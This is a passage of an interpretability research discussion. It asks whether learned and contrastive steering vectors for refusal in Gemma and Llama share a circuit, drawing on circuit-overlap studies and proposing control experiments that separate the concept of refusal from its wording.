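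Comparing the cosines before and after removing entries would be a better test. If the learned and contrastive vectors share an effective part and differ in parts that have no effect, removing the insensitive entries should raise their cosines well above 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues chose not to measure the cosines of the reduced vectors because they considered cosines less informative when most entries are zero.

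### From a shared circuit to a shared concept

The overlap makes one version of the fine-tuning description unlikely for refusal, namely that a learned vector produces the words "I cannot" through parts of the network that the contrastive vector hardly uses. The low cosine similarities between the vectors therefore exaggerate how much their mechanisms differ.

It is harder to tell whether the shared circuit is specific to the concept of refusal. In the importance formula, only the change in u depends directly on the steering vector. The gradient depends mostly on the tokens being compared, and all three vectors lead to similar refusals, so edges close to the output would tend to rank high for any vector that makes the model write "I cannot". In Gemma, 31% to 38% of the 100 most important edges led directly to the output matrix.

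Circuits found in this way can overlap even when the tasks have little in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied the same gradient method to six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models, among them the Gemma and Llama models used for refusal. They counted whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) instead of edges. On average, of the components that appeared in at least one of two tasks' circuits, 56% appeared in both. For circuits of equal size, that is an overlap of 72% on the measure used for refusal. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

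The choice of attribution method mattered more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani analysed a single task with two methods, the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their components. For circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, disabling a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks that probably do general work. A shared backbone for refusal could consist partly of such blocks.

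Edges are more specific than components, and other results suggest that edge circuits carry information about the task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same gradient method on edges in five models. Sums written in digits and in words had similar circuits, but the circuit was different when the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. Swapping circuits between tasks can also fail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a circuit for completing sequences had a faithfulness of −0.15 on a task about identifying the right name in a sentence, and the circuit for names scored 0.14 on sequences. The successful swaps between refusal vectors are therefore a real finding, which a comparison with random circuits alone would not have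 established.

But these comparisons are between tasks with different answers, while the three refusal vectors share both the concept and the output. Separating the effect of the concept from that of the output would require a vector trained to produce the same words for an unrelated reason, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. For example, it could be trained to make the model say "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" whenever it is asked to open an attachment, and then applied to all requests. If its circuit also overlapped with the refusal circuits by 90%, the overlap would reflect the wording. They also did not test a vector for an unrelated behavior, such as answering in French, which would show how much two circuits overlap merely because both start at layer 15.

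Changing which words count as a refusal would be another way to separate the concept from its wording. Shih and colleagues ran a similar test on function vectors, keeping the task the same but giving the answers new labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not switch with the labels, so part of it was tied to particular words. For refusal, one could instruct the model to decline by writing "blue". Steering should then make the model write "blue" if the vector encodes refusal, but not if it promotes the usual phrases.

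Even a circuit that belongs to the concept would not establish that the vectors represent the concept in the same way. Shih and colleagues edited a hidden bit in two versions of a task, and one or two directions were enough to hold the bit in both. In one version, a single attention connection carried 94% of the effect of the edit, while in the other no single component carried more than 24%. How a model stores something can therefore vary separately from how later layers use it.

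The evidence on learned vectors in the middle layers also comes from a single concept, refusal, in models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, at one layer per model. Cheng and colleagues chose that layer because the contrastive vector worked best there. Refusal is an unusually favourable case, since safety training gives chat models a strong and uniform way of declining, and most vectors that trigger it may use the same circuit. A learned vector for a concept without a standard response, such as an author's style, might share much less of its circuit with the contrastive vector.
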